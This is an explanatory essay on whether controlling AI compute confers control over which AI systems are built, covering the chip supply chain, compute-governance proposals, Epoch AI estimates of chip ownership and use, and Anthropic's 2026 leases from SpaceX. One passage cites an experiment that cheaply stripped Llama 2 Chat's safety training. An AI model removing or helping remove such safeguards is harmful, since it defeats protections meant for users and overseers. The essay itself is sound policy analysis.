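# Does controlling compute give control over which AI systems are built?

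## What owning compute means and what controlling an AI system means

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI systems, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. The chips are specialised and expensive, and large data centres hold thousands of them. A few companies and governments own the chips, sell them or regulate their sale. Since at least 2018, researchers have asked whether this gives those companies and governments control over AI. The answer depends on what a chip's owner can decide, and a chip passes between several parties before it is used to produce a finished AI model.

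### From the chip to the model

A company such as Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. It determines what the chips can do and chooses which customers to sell them to. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and decides how much of its capacity each designer gets. It uses lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Governments can block a sale that both sides want through export controls, which are laws that require a licence before certain goods go to certain countries or users.

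The buyer becomes the owner, who holds title to the chips or the data centre and decides where the chips go and who runs them. The operator runs the data centre. It connects the chips to power and to the network, admits users and can cut them off. Owner and operator are often the same company, as with the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The developer designs and trains the model, on its own chips or on rented ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI development took place on rented chips, which developers reach over a network. A regulator with a list of owners therefore has only limited information about what the chips are doing.

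The developer gets a file of numbers for its money. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the chips run the function on a piece of data, measure how far the output is from the right one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The work is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 with 25 zeros after it. An Nvidia H100 chip can do up to 990 trillion FLOP a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves about 30% of that. At this rate, 20,000 H100s would need 39 days to train GPT-4.

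Developers also use compute for experiments, the smaller runs researchers use to test ideas before committing to a large one, and for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. A single answer takes very little compute, and one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. But popular models answer a great many requests, and Amazon's cloud business once said inference made up 90% of its workload. A developer that loses its chips may be unable to finish training a model, continue its research, or run the service that pays for both.

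### Five powers

"Control" of compute can mean any of five powers:

1. to deny compute, by refusing it or withdrawing it;
2. to see what users do with it;
3. to set the terms on which they may use it;
4. to choose what to build with it;
5. to keep the weights that come out.

An operator's strongest power is to deny customers access to compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assesses what a data-centre company can technically do to its customers and rates closing an account "highly feasible". The company has access to the hardware, physically and through its management software, and such companies already cut customers off routinely.

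The operator can see only part of what its customers do. It knows how much compute each customer uses because it bills by the chip-hour. It can probably also tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, since a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic and a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. But Heim and colleagues found that the operator could not check what data went into a model, or even which model a customer was running, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove these things without revealing their code or data.

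An operator's power to set terms means little if nobody can check whether customers follow them. An operator can use its own billing records to enforce a limit on total FLOP, and it can demand proof that a customer has notified the government before a large run begins. But for a clause about the content of the training data, it must rely largely on the customer's word.

The developer decides what to build by choosing the data, the model's design and the training method. Operational control is the power to decide day to day what the chips do, including which models train on them. When chips are leased, the tenant usually has this control.

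Controlling a model's weights is different from controlling chips, because the weights are a file that is easy to copy. Someone who has the weights can run the model on any suitable chips and can also alter it cheaply. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used $200 and one chip to strip Llama 2 Chat of the safety training that Meta had spent heavily on. Llama 2 Chat is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

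An invented example shows how the five can be separated. An insurance company buys 10,000 chips as an investment and hires a data-centre firm to run them. The firm rents them all for two years to a start-up that is training a model to read medical scans. The rental contract forbids military work. A hospital chain has paid for part of the training in return for a copy of the weights every few months. In month fourteen the start-up misses a payment, and the data-centre firm closes its account, which stops the training that afternoon. But the start-up and the hospital chain both have the copy from month twelve, and either can run it on a few dozen chips elsewhere. The insurer owns all the chips but made none of these decisions. If it had wanted to stop the training, it would have had to persuade the data-centre firm or go to court.

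### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that governments can nevertheless do a lot with compute. They say compute matters because models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more of it. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010. They also argue that governments can get hold of compute, unlike the other ingredients of AI.

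Large compute clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the buildings that house such machines cover several football fields. In 2023, only about 140 data centres worldwide belonged to the largest size class.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms lack both features. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it, and in the 1970s the US government failed to stop the spread of the RSA encryption method.

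Compute can be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up what each can do, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. The EU's AI Act uses this measurability by placing stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The supply chain for compute is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip, and TSMC and ASML dominated earlier steps in production. A rule that applies to a few companies can therefore cover nearly every advanced chip in the world.

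How much of this works in practice is disputed. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, surveyed the legal obstacles and concluded that the main constraint was political rather than technological. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policy proposals rely on chips being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. Both can be right, because they concern different powers. Operators already know how to close an account, but Sastry and colleagues themselves call enforcement through chips that report on their own workloads or block forbidden ones highly speculative. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which models are inside it.

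They argue from the four properties that governments could do three things better: see who is developing what, enforce rules, and allocate, meaning influence which AI systems are built, when, and by whom. The four properties alone do not support the claim that governments would have this power to choose.

### A necessary input is not a sufficient one

Suppose a developer needs C FLOP within a fixed time to train a system. A party that controls all the world's compute can prevent the system from being built by refusing to supply that compute. If other parties hold chips that could deliver U FLOP in the same time, refusal works only while U is smaller than C. A party that controls 90% of the world's chips therefore can't prevent a system that can be trained on the remaining 10%.

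U grows as new suppliers appear, and C falls as developers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability they get from a given amount of compute. For some systems, C was small from the start. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took less than 10²³ FLOP, under a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. If a system's weights are already public, people can use it without training it themselves.

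Choosing which AI systems are built requires more than preventing some from being built, because a model also needs data, algorithms and people who know how to combine them. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as others had before them. Someone who owned every chip on earth would still need to find people able to build the model they wanted.

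Of the detailed proposals that Sastry and colleagues discuss under "allocation", only one would let the holders of compute choose which AI system is built. It is a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, in which the chip owners would themselves be the developer. A quota on chip production would slow everybody down, but Sastry and colleagues concede that it would not help a government select who gets chips, except by pricing some buyers out. A government "compute reserve" would buy most or all of the best chips and then resell them or lease time on them. The government could choose the recipients, but the recipients would still choose what to build. The same is true of subsidised compute for universities. In another scheme, chips would start a large training run only after several parties had signed for it cryptographically. Those parties could only block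 runs that a developer had proposed. Sastry and colleagues admit that allocation is "a blunt tool". It depends on knowing in advance who will do good with the chips, and most users will do both good and harm.

A sole supplier can, however, come close to choosing which systems are built by threatening to refuse compute. It can tell a developer to build the medical model or go without, much as patrons have always got particular works made. But the threat works only if the developer would rather comply than give up, and if the supplier can tell whether it has complied. The findings of Heim and colleagues make it doubtful that a supplier could check anything beyond the size and type of the workload. Once there is a second supplier, the threat is only as strong as the difficulty of switching.

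Some advocates want control over compute only for the power to prevent development. Barnett and Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. They want an international "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier development everywhere, and they look to controls on specialised chips to help provide it. Their plan doesn't require a chip controller to choose what developers build, but a large U would weaken it. They list the viability of compute governance among the questions that still need research.

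Ball (2025) draws a similar distinction from a sceptical position in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He grants that "there is no frontier AI without frontier compute". But he argues that governments have used control of compute to limit or deny access to it, and a country has no reason to deny compute to its own economy. He considers compute unsuitable for governing AI domestically, except through modest bargains such as faster building permits for data centres that accept strict cybersecurity rules.

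### Does renting make ownership unimportant?

If anyone can rent a chip, it may not matter much who owns it. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chips are capital, and capital goes where it earns most. A ban on selling chips acts like a large tax, which shifts prices and encourages smuggling but does not stop the flow of chips. A data centre's location makes little difference to its users, except for high-frequency traders. Even if China made every chip and had electricity at half the price, the post argues, OpenAI could get the compute by paying twice as much for it. On this view, the gains go to whoever makes the best use of AI, and the contest over chip factories matters little.

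In the comments under the post, one commenter who works on chip export policy objected that the chip market is far from frictionless, and that a country's supply of chips determines whether it can train its own models, run them and offer cloud services to others. Export controls can matter even if some chips get past them, since a country with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI agents of equal quality. Erich Grunewald added that large developers dislike merely renting compute because it costs more, is less certain and gives them less say over how the cluster is set up, so they build their own data centres or sign exclusive partnerships. A government can also order its cloud companies to refuse foreign customers, and in a war it can seize any compute on its territory.

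The post's author conceded that rented compute was much less interchangeable than he had assumed. He added a note saying that export controls on chips probably do matter, though he still doubted that policy on chip production would. The exchange offers informed opinion rather than measurements, but the concession seems right. A tenant who leases compute controls how it is used, but the landlord can still deny access. How much that power matters depends on how quickly the tenant can find equivalent compute elsewhere. For large clusters this has been slow, and in 2024 companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for big orders. Ownership therefore matters more to someone halfway through a training run on tens of thousands of chips than to someone who needs a few dozen for inference.

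### Backfire and concentration

Denying a party compute also gives it a reason to stop needing the supplier. Ball thinks that American export controls worked reasonably well at first and also drove China to redouble its investment in its own chips. He calls a rival chip industry inevitable, and once it exists the power to deny is gone. In the terms used above, each use of that power tends to raise U. Countries other than rivals may react this way too. Bernabei and colleagues expected countries with young AI industries, including France and the United Arab Emirates, to be reluctant to join an American-led regime.

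"Inevitable" is a strong word. China was working towards chip independence long before the controls of October 2022, so the controls did not cause all of its effort since then. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique behind the most advanced chips, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Controls that work for fifteen years may be enough for someone who expects the decisive period in AI to fall within ten. Ball's point applies most to those who want controls that work permanently.

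Rising efficiency poses a similar problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that it should be enough to govern the frontier as it moves, because those with the most compute will very likely stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. This is a fair reply if the concern is who leads. It is weaker if the aim is to keep a fixed, dangerous capability out of reach permanently, because protection then depends on the defences rather than on denying access to the capability.

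The remaining objection is that controlling compute could do harm even if it worked. Sastry and colleagues warn that a central authority over compute could entrench the powerful, be captured by companies, and gather valuable commercial secrets in one place, where spies would target them. If every chip had a remote off switch, anyone who hacked it could shut the chips down. Ball adds that a central AI regulator would give doctors, lawyers, teachers and every other profession threatened by AI a single place to lobby for delay, and that monitoring hardware would be at best a government-mandated security hole and at worst a means of surveillance. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the verifying and why anyone should trust them. They cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple open a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break in before a court could hear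 the case, so the legal question is still open. Even Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt, rate the risk that it would lock in a harmful regime as medium, and they rate that risk as high for a project in which the US government took control of AI development everywhere.

Sastry and colleagues respond that rules should cover only the AI chips in large data centres, which in 2022 made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, and should exempt consumer hardware. They say governments should reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, review the rules at least once a year, and write procedural safeguards into statute. These limits are sensible, but the exemption for small users works only while frontier training needs specialised chips in large data centres, which Sastry and colleagues accept could change. The safeguards also don't restrict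 the companies that already own the chips and can close a customer's account without any new law. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that those companies were using their position for political or ideological ends, but added that this could happen in future.

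## Who owned the chips and who used them at the end of 2025

The research group Epoch AI estimated who owned the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and who used them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The two lists look quite different. Google tops the list of owners, while OpenAI, which may have used more compute than any other developer, owned almost no chips.

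Both lists use H100-equivalents, which express any stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. (The H100's rating for 16-bit numbers is half that.) One million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures compare rated speeds, and a chip's actual usefulness depends on the job.

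### The owners

At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute.

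Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. Its *Methodology* describes how it calculates the number of chips sold from the chip makers' revenue and average prices, then splits Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. For 2025, Epoch estimated about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta and 9% each for Amazon and Google. It raised Meta's share from 11% because Meta's capital spending was growing fast, and an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a smaller part of that spending.

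Epoch also corrects for discounts. If large buyers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their spending suggests. Finally, Epoch repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number at random. It uses the median result as its estimate and the range that holds 90% of the results as the margin of error. That margin reflects only the uncertainties Epoch identified, so it doesn't account for mistakes such as double counting. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and cut the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

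The corrected total is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running by then. A chip maker books a sale when it delivers the chip, often to a company that assembles servers. Someone must then build the server, ship it and install it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore counts the chips sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents, as the stock operating in December. If the delay was six months, only 12 million were operating. The length of the delay matters because sales were growing so fast that a fifth of the total was sold in the last three months of 2025.

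The figure for China leaves out two things, the first of which is chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or were diverted, and scales this up on the guess that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half. Adding the middle figure brings China's share of the world total to 8% or 9%, still far below Google's.

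China's 5% also leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, because Epoch credits those chips to the cloud company that owns them. This omission is the bigger problem for judging who can train a large model, because there is an estimate for smuggled chips but not for rented capacity.

### The users

The estimates of use cover five developers. They count all the chips each developer had available for research, training and inference, including idle ones.

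| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of 16 million operating | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta |
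| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | SpaceXAI itself |

The median estimates for the five companies add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million operating. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million, or 18%. If a longer installation delay meant that only 12 million were operating, their share would be 24%. The share of all five would also rise, but by less, because the delay would lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

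The five estimates aren't equally reliable. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed that the data centres it used had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and gets 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic rests on a guess by its rival OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each chip. For Meta, the main unknown is how much of its compute went to its AI lab. Epoch assumes between 33% and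 80%, and calls the assumption "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres near Memphis, though Epoch's documentation puts its total at 635,000 rather than 615,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic had operational control of most of the compute in their rows. The exception is compute that cloud companies use to sell access to the developers' models, as when a business uses Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic pays for the chips that process those requests, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. They make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, but Anthropic may be unable to move them to research. Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's models, but on chips that OpenAI did not pay for. Those chips are probably missing from OpenAI's figure, and counting them could raise it by up to about 25%.

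That leaves about 10 million operating H100-equivalents outside the five. Epoch AI doesn't give a full breakdown, but says this compute is likely used by smaller developers, for inference with open-weight models, and for AI in images, biology and robotics. Google and Meta use a good part of the compute they own to recommend content and advertisements. So this compute is already in use, even though the leading developers don't have it.

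As of early December 2026, Epoch had not extended either list past the end of 2025, and the totals will have changed a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, which it supplies to Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in all of 2025. SpaceX used nearly all the chips it owned at the end of 2025 but has since begun renting chips to competitors. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, regardless of who owns it.

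### How Google divides its compute

Google is the best test of what ownership gives a developer, because it owns more chips than anyone and also has a leading AI lab, Google DeepMind. Yet DeepMind's estimated compute is slightly below OpenAI's. Epoch AI gets there in four steps:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents: 3.7 million in TPUs and 1.2 million in Nvidia chips.
2. About 69% of these were installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million.
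3. About half of those served Google Cloud, the business that sells computing to other companies, and half served Google itself.
4. DeepMind's work took about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. The average is 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million.

The third step has the best evidence. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. It isn't clear whether these shares were of chips, power or money. Some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models, which businesses buy access to there. The rest of that half, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, went mainly to outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes directly with DeepMind. DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products shared the internal half with recommender systems, search,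 maps, translation and much else.

Epoch admits that the percentages in the fourth step are largely guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training work alone used about 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud, because almost nothing would be left for Google's other products after Gemini's consumer use. Even if DeepMind's share were two thirds, over a million running H100-equivalents would have gone to other uses.

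Google could in principle have given DeepMind far more chips, but it would have had to break contracts with cloud customers or take chips from the systems that support its advertising income. Google owns its chips, so it makes this choice itself, whereas OpenAI must find a supplier. Still, each chip Google gives to DeepMind could have earned money elsewhere, and the several people at Google who make these decisions disagree about them.

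Noam Shazeer's case gives some idea of how Google divides compute among its projects. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, and left Google in 2021 to help found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI that gave it rights to the start-up's technology and brought Shazeer back, and he became one of the leaders of Gemini (Quartz, 2026). Less than two years later he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, he left for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal revealed the note in a report that the Hindustan Times carried as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. According to the same report, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for dividing compute and moves it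 to projects he thinks are important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, has expressed frustration at how little compute went to long-term research.

The order of events doesn't prove that the cut drove Shazeer out. He publicly called leaving "a difficult decision", praised his colleagues and did not mention compute. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) counted his departure among several that week, as labs well beyond Google competed for researchers. The note is better evidence that an executive at the world's largest chip owner, whom the company had paid a large sum to bring back, could not get the compute he wanted for his team. Someone above him had decided that a different system mattered more. An owner that also develops AI can therefore use its internal budget to choose what gets built, which a company that only rents out its chips can't do.

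When Shazeer left, Google kept its chips and the Gemini weights but could not keep his expertise. He joined a company that rents nearly all of its compute. A researcher of his standing needs access to a great many chips, but his employer does not need to own them. Because researchers like him can leave for companies that rent, a chip owner is less free to ignore them, although few other developers could have offered Shazeer compute on Google's scale.

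### If the spare capacity disappears

OpenAI and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips. A deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI assumes that the two together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share after t years would be 20% × (4/3)ᵗ, which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If Google, Meta and others also grow quickly, the compute outside the leading developers would run out sooner.

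The result is sensitive to small differences in growth. Epoch AI later estimated that compute spending was growing four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI. It also found that the compute sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute when prices are changing. But if the two developers tripled their compute each year while the world's grew 2.5 times, their share would take nearly four years to double. Much of the remaining compute is also tied up in long contracts, which the leading developers would have to wait out or buy out. Their share seems fairly likely to grow, but the projected date seems unreliable.

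A shortage strengthens an owner's power to deny compute, because it lowers U, the compute that a refused developer could still get elsewhere. Chips that other tenants have already reserved for five years add little to U. Prices and contracts had begun to reflect the shortage by 2026. The yearly rate for an H100 rose 60% in twelve months, according to the Hindustan Times, and cloud companies that once rented chips without a long commitment now wanted contracts of several years, often with as much as 30% paid in advance. Some asked start-ups to find a guarantor. Meta considered supplying chips to Anthropic but decided not to for the time being.

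Small developers have the least bargaining power. Needing only a few chips helps less when suppliers prefer customers who sign for years. In 2025, one start-up needed just 120 chips for two months of training and could not find a suitable contract, so its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, set up a cluster for the companies it funds.

The largest tenants could have more leverage over owners. If two developers came to rent most of the world's AI chips, an owner that dropped one of them would have few other customers able to rent as many. An owner also can't move chips to a better project partway through a long contract without breaking it. The balance of power would depend on whether there were more big owners than big tenants, and on whether the tenants kept renting instead of buying their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly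 interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

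## Anthropic's leases of chips owned by its competitors

During 2026 Anthropic rented far more compute than before, much of it from companies that sell competing models. One of them is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI company xAI and trains the Grok models. From early 2027, SpaceX can end its leases to Anthropic with three months' notice. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for six to ten years. These terms affect how much power an owner and a tenant that compete have over each other.

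### The lease of Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, in 2024 to train Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips with over 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic wrote in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the chips would serve its paying subscribers, and the same day it doubled the limits on how much they could use its coding tool.

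Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" three months earlier (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*). But Grok had too few users to fill the data centre. One analyst told Roytburg that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

Colossus 1 also suited Anthropic's purpose better than SpaceX's. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had run into delays linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The network was ageing, and the building held several generations of Nvidia chips. In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange results, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Inference suffers much less from this, because a small group of similar chips can answer a request on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's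 Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives the mixture of chips as a likely reason for the lease. SpaceX had already moved Grok's training to a newer site, Colossus 2, so the chips it leased to Anthropic were the ones it could most easily spare.

The price became public on 20 May, when SpaceX filed its prospectus, the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Under the terms quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Either party could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Newspapers multiplied the monthly fee by the number of months, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

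A week later Musk described a much shorter lease of 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight", and he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". SpaceX's prospectus had included the same notice period but no 180-day term. Six months at the full rate would be $7.5 billion, a sixth of the sum in the headlines.

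The companies then enlarged the deal several times. Anthropic published its own prospectus on 26 October, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) sets out the amended terms. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Either side can give 90 days' notice only once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so the contracts could end in late April and late June at the earliest.

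The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion every month from December to June, it would pay less than $22 billion before it could leave both contracts. In the short term, though, SpaceX is a very large supplier. Anthropic spent roughly $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and $8.9 billion of that fell in the first half. Its total compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter was thus about $3.3 billion a month, only slightly more than SpaceX's full monthly fee.

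### Musk's claim that he could "reclaim the compute"

When Musk explained the lease in May, he wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if their AI harmed humanity. Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new form of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

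It is not publicly known whether any contract contains such a right. Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. The exit terms disclosed in the two prospectuses cover fixed periods and notice, with no condition about harm. A prospectus only summarises a contract, so the contract itself could still contain such a condition. But Musk may have been giving his own reason for wanting an ordinary right to cancel.

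Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can give notice without relying on a harm clause. It might do so because it wants the chips for Grok, another customer offers more, or Musk dislikes something Claude has done. A harm clause could let SpaceX act immediately, even during the fixed periods. SpaceX is also technically able to cut Anthropic off on any day, as Heim and colleagues found for data-centre operators generally, but the contract determines whether doing so would be a breach that SpaceX had to pay for.

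Ninety days is a short time to replace a site the size of Colossus 1, but it is plenty of time to copy the weights elsewhere and to finish or move whatever is running. Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and others, so if it lost SpaceX's chips it would have less capacity but keep the same models. The "reclaim" right is therefore a poor safety measure, because if Claude did start harming humanity, SpaceX could stop it only on SpaceX's own chips.

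A company that leases chips from several owners keeps some control over how its AI gets applied, although Andrew Moore, who used to run AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that this control belongs to whoever controls the data centre. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If SpaceX withdrew its chips, it would decide how much compute Anthropic lost, but Anthropic could still choose which work to cut, for example by taking chips from research to keep its customers' service running, or the reverse.

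SpaceX could influence Anthropic with a threat it never carried out, because a company at risk of losing much of its compute might hesitate to release a model its lessor objected to. But a developer cannot tell what to build from a phrase as vague as "harm humanity", and Musk's view of Anthropic has changed quickly. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that by July he was promising not to sabotage the company. Gene Munster, an investor who gave the lease an 80% chance of lasting two years, told Roytburg that the provision's wording mattered less than who applied it. As of mid-November, there were no reports of either company giving notice.

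### SpaceX turns to renting

Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, soon became a large SpaceX tenant too. It agreed to rent capacity until June 2029 for about $920 million a month, or about $800 million according to The New York Times. Either side can also end that contract at 90 days' notice, according to UDN's *Google擬向SpaceX租更多算力*, a report from Taiwan. Google therefore rents chips to Anthropic and rents others from SpaceX, and all three companies sell competing models.

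By November, SpaceX was making more than half its revenue from renting compute (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk sidelined some of the company's own AI projects, including its image generator, Grok Imagine, and warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. He also reportedly told them to put revenue per chip ahead of AI benchmark scores (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*).

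Anthropic and Google had no say over SpaceX's research plans, but the rent they offered helped change them. SpaceX could now see how much a better-funded competitor would pay for each chip it kept for Grok. It could refuse the money, but a newly listed company that has lost billions on AI would struggle to justify that to its shareholders.

In early December, SpaceX was itself looking for chips to rent. Musk asked other providers for chips that were already online, writing that SpaceX "desperately" wanted them for Grok's inference so that it could use the whole unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that he named no provider and no price. SpaceX owned hundreds of thousands of chips that it couldn't use because it had promised them to tenants. It couldn't lawfully end the Anthropic contracts before late April without Anthropic's agreement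 or a breach.

On 11 November an account on X published what it described as notes from a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts. According to the notes, Anthropic's lease with SpaceX would not continue past the middle of 2027. Infobae reports that neither company confirmed this, and that Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. He later said that Anthropic would probably stay and might want another 10 gigawatts.

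On 25 November the consultancy SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. According to details relayed by Sen, SpaceX was offering these chips to new tenants from early 2027 at around $5 per chip-hour, below a recent market price of $6.53. It had also cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

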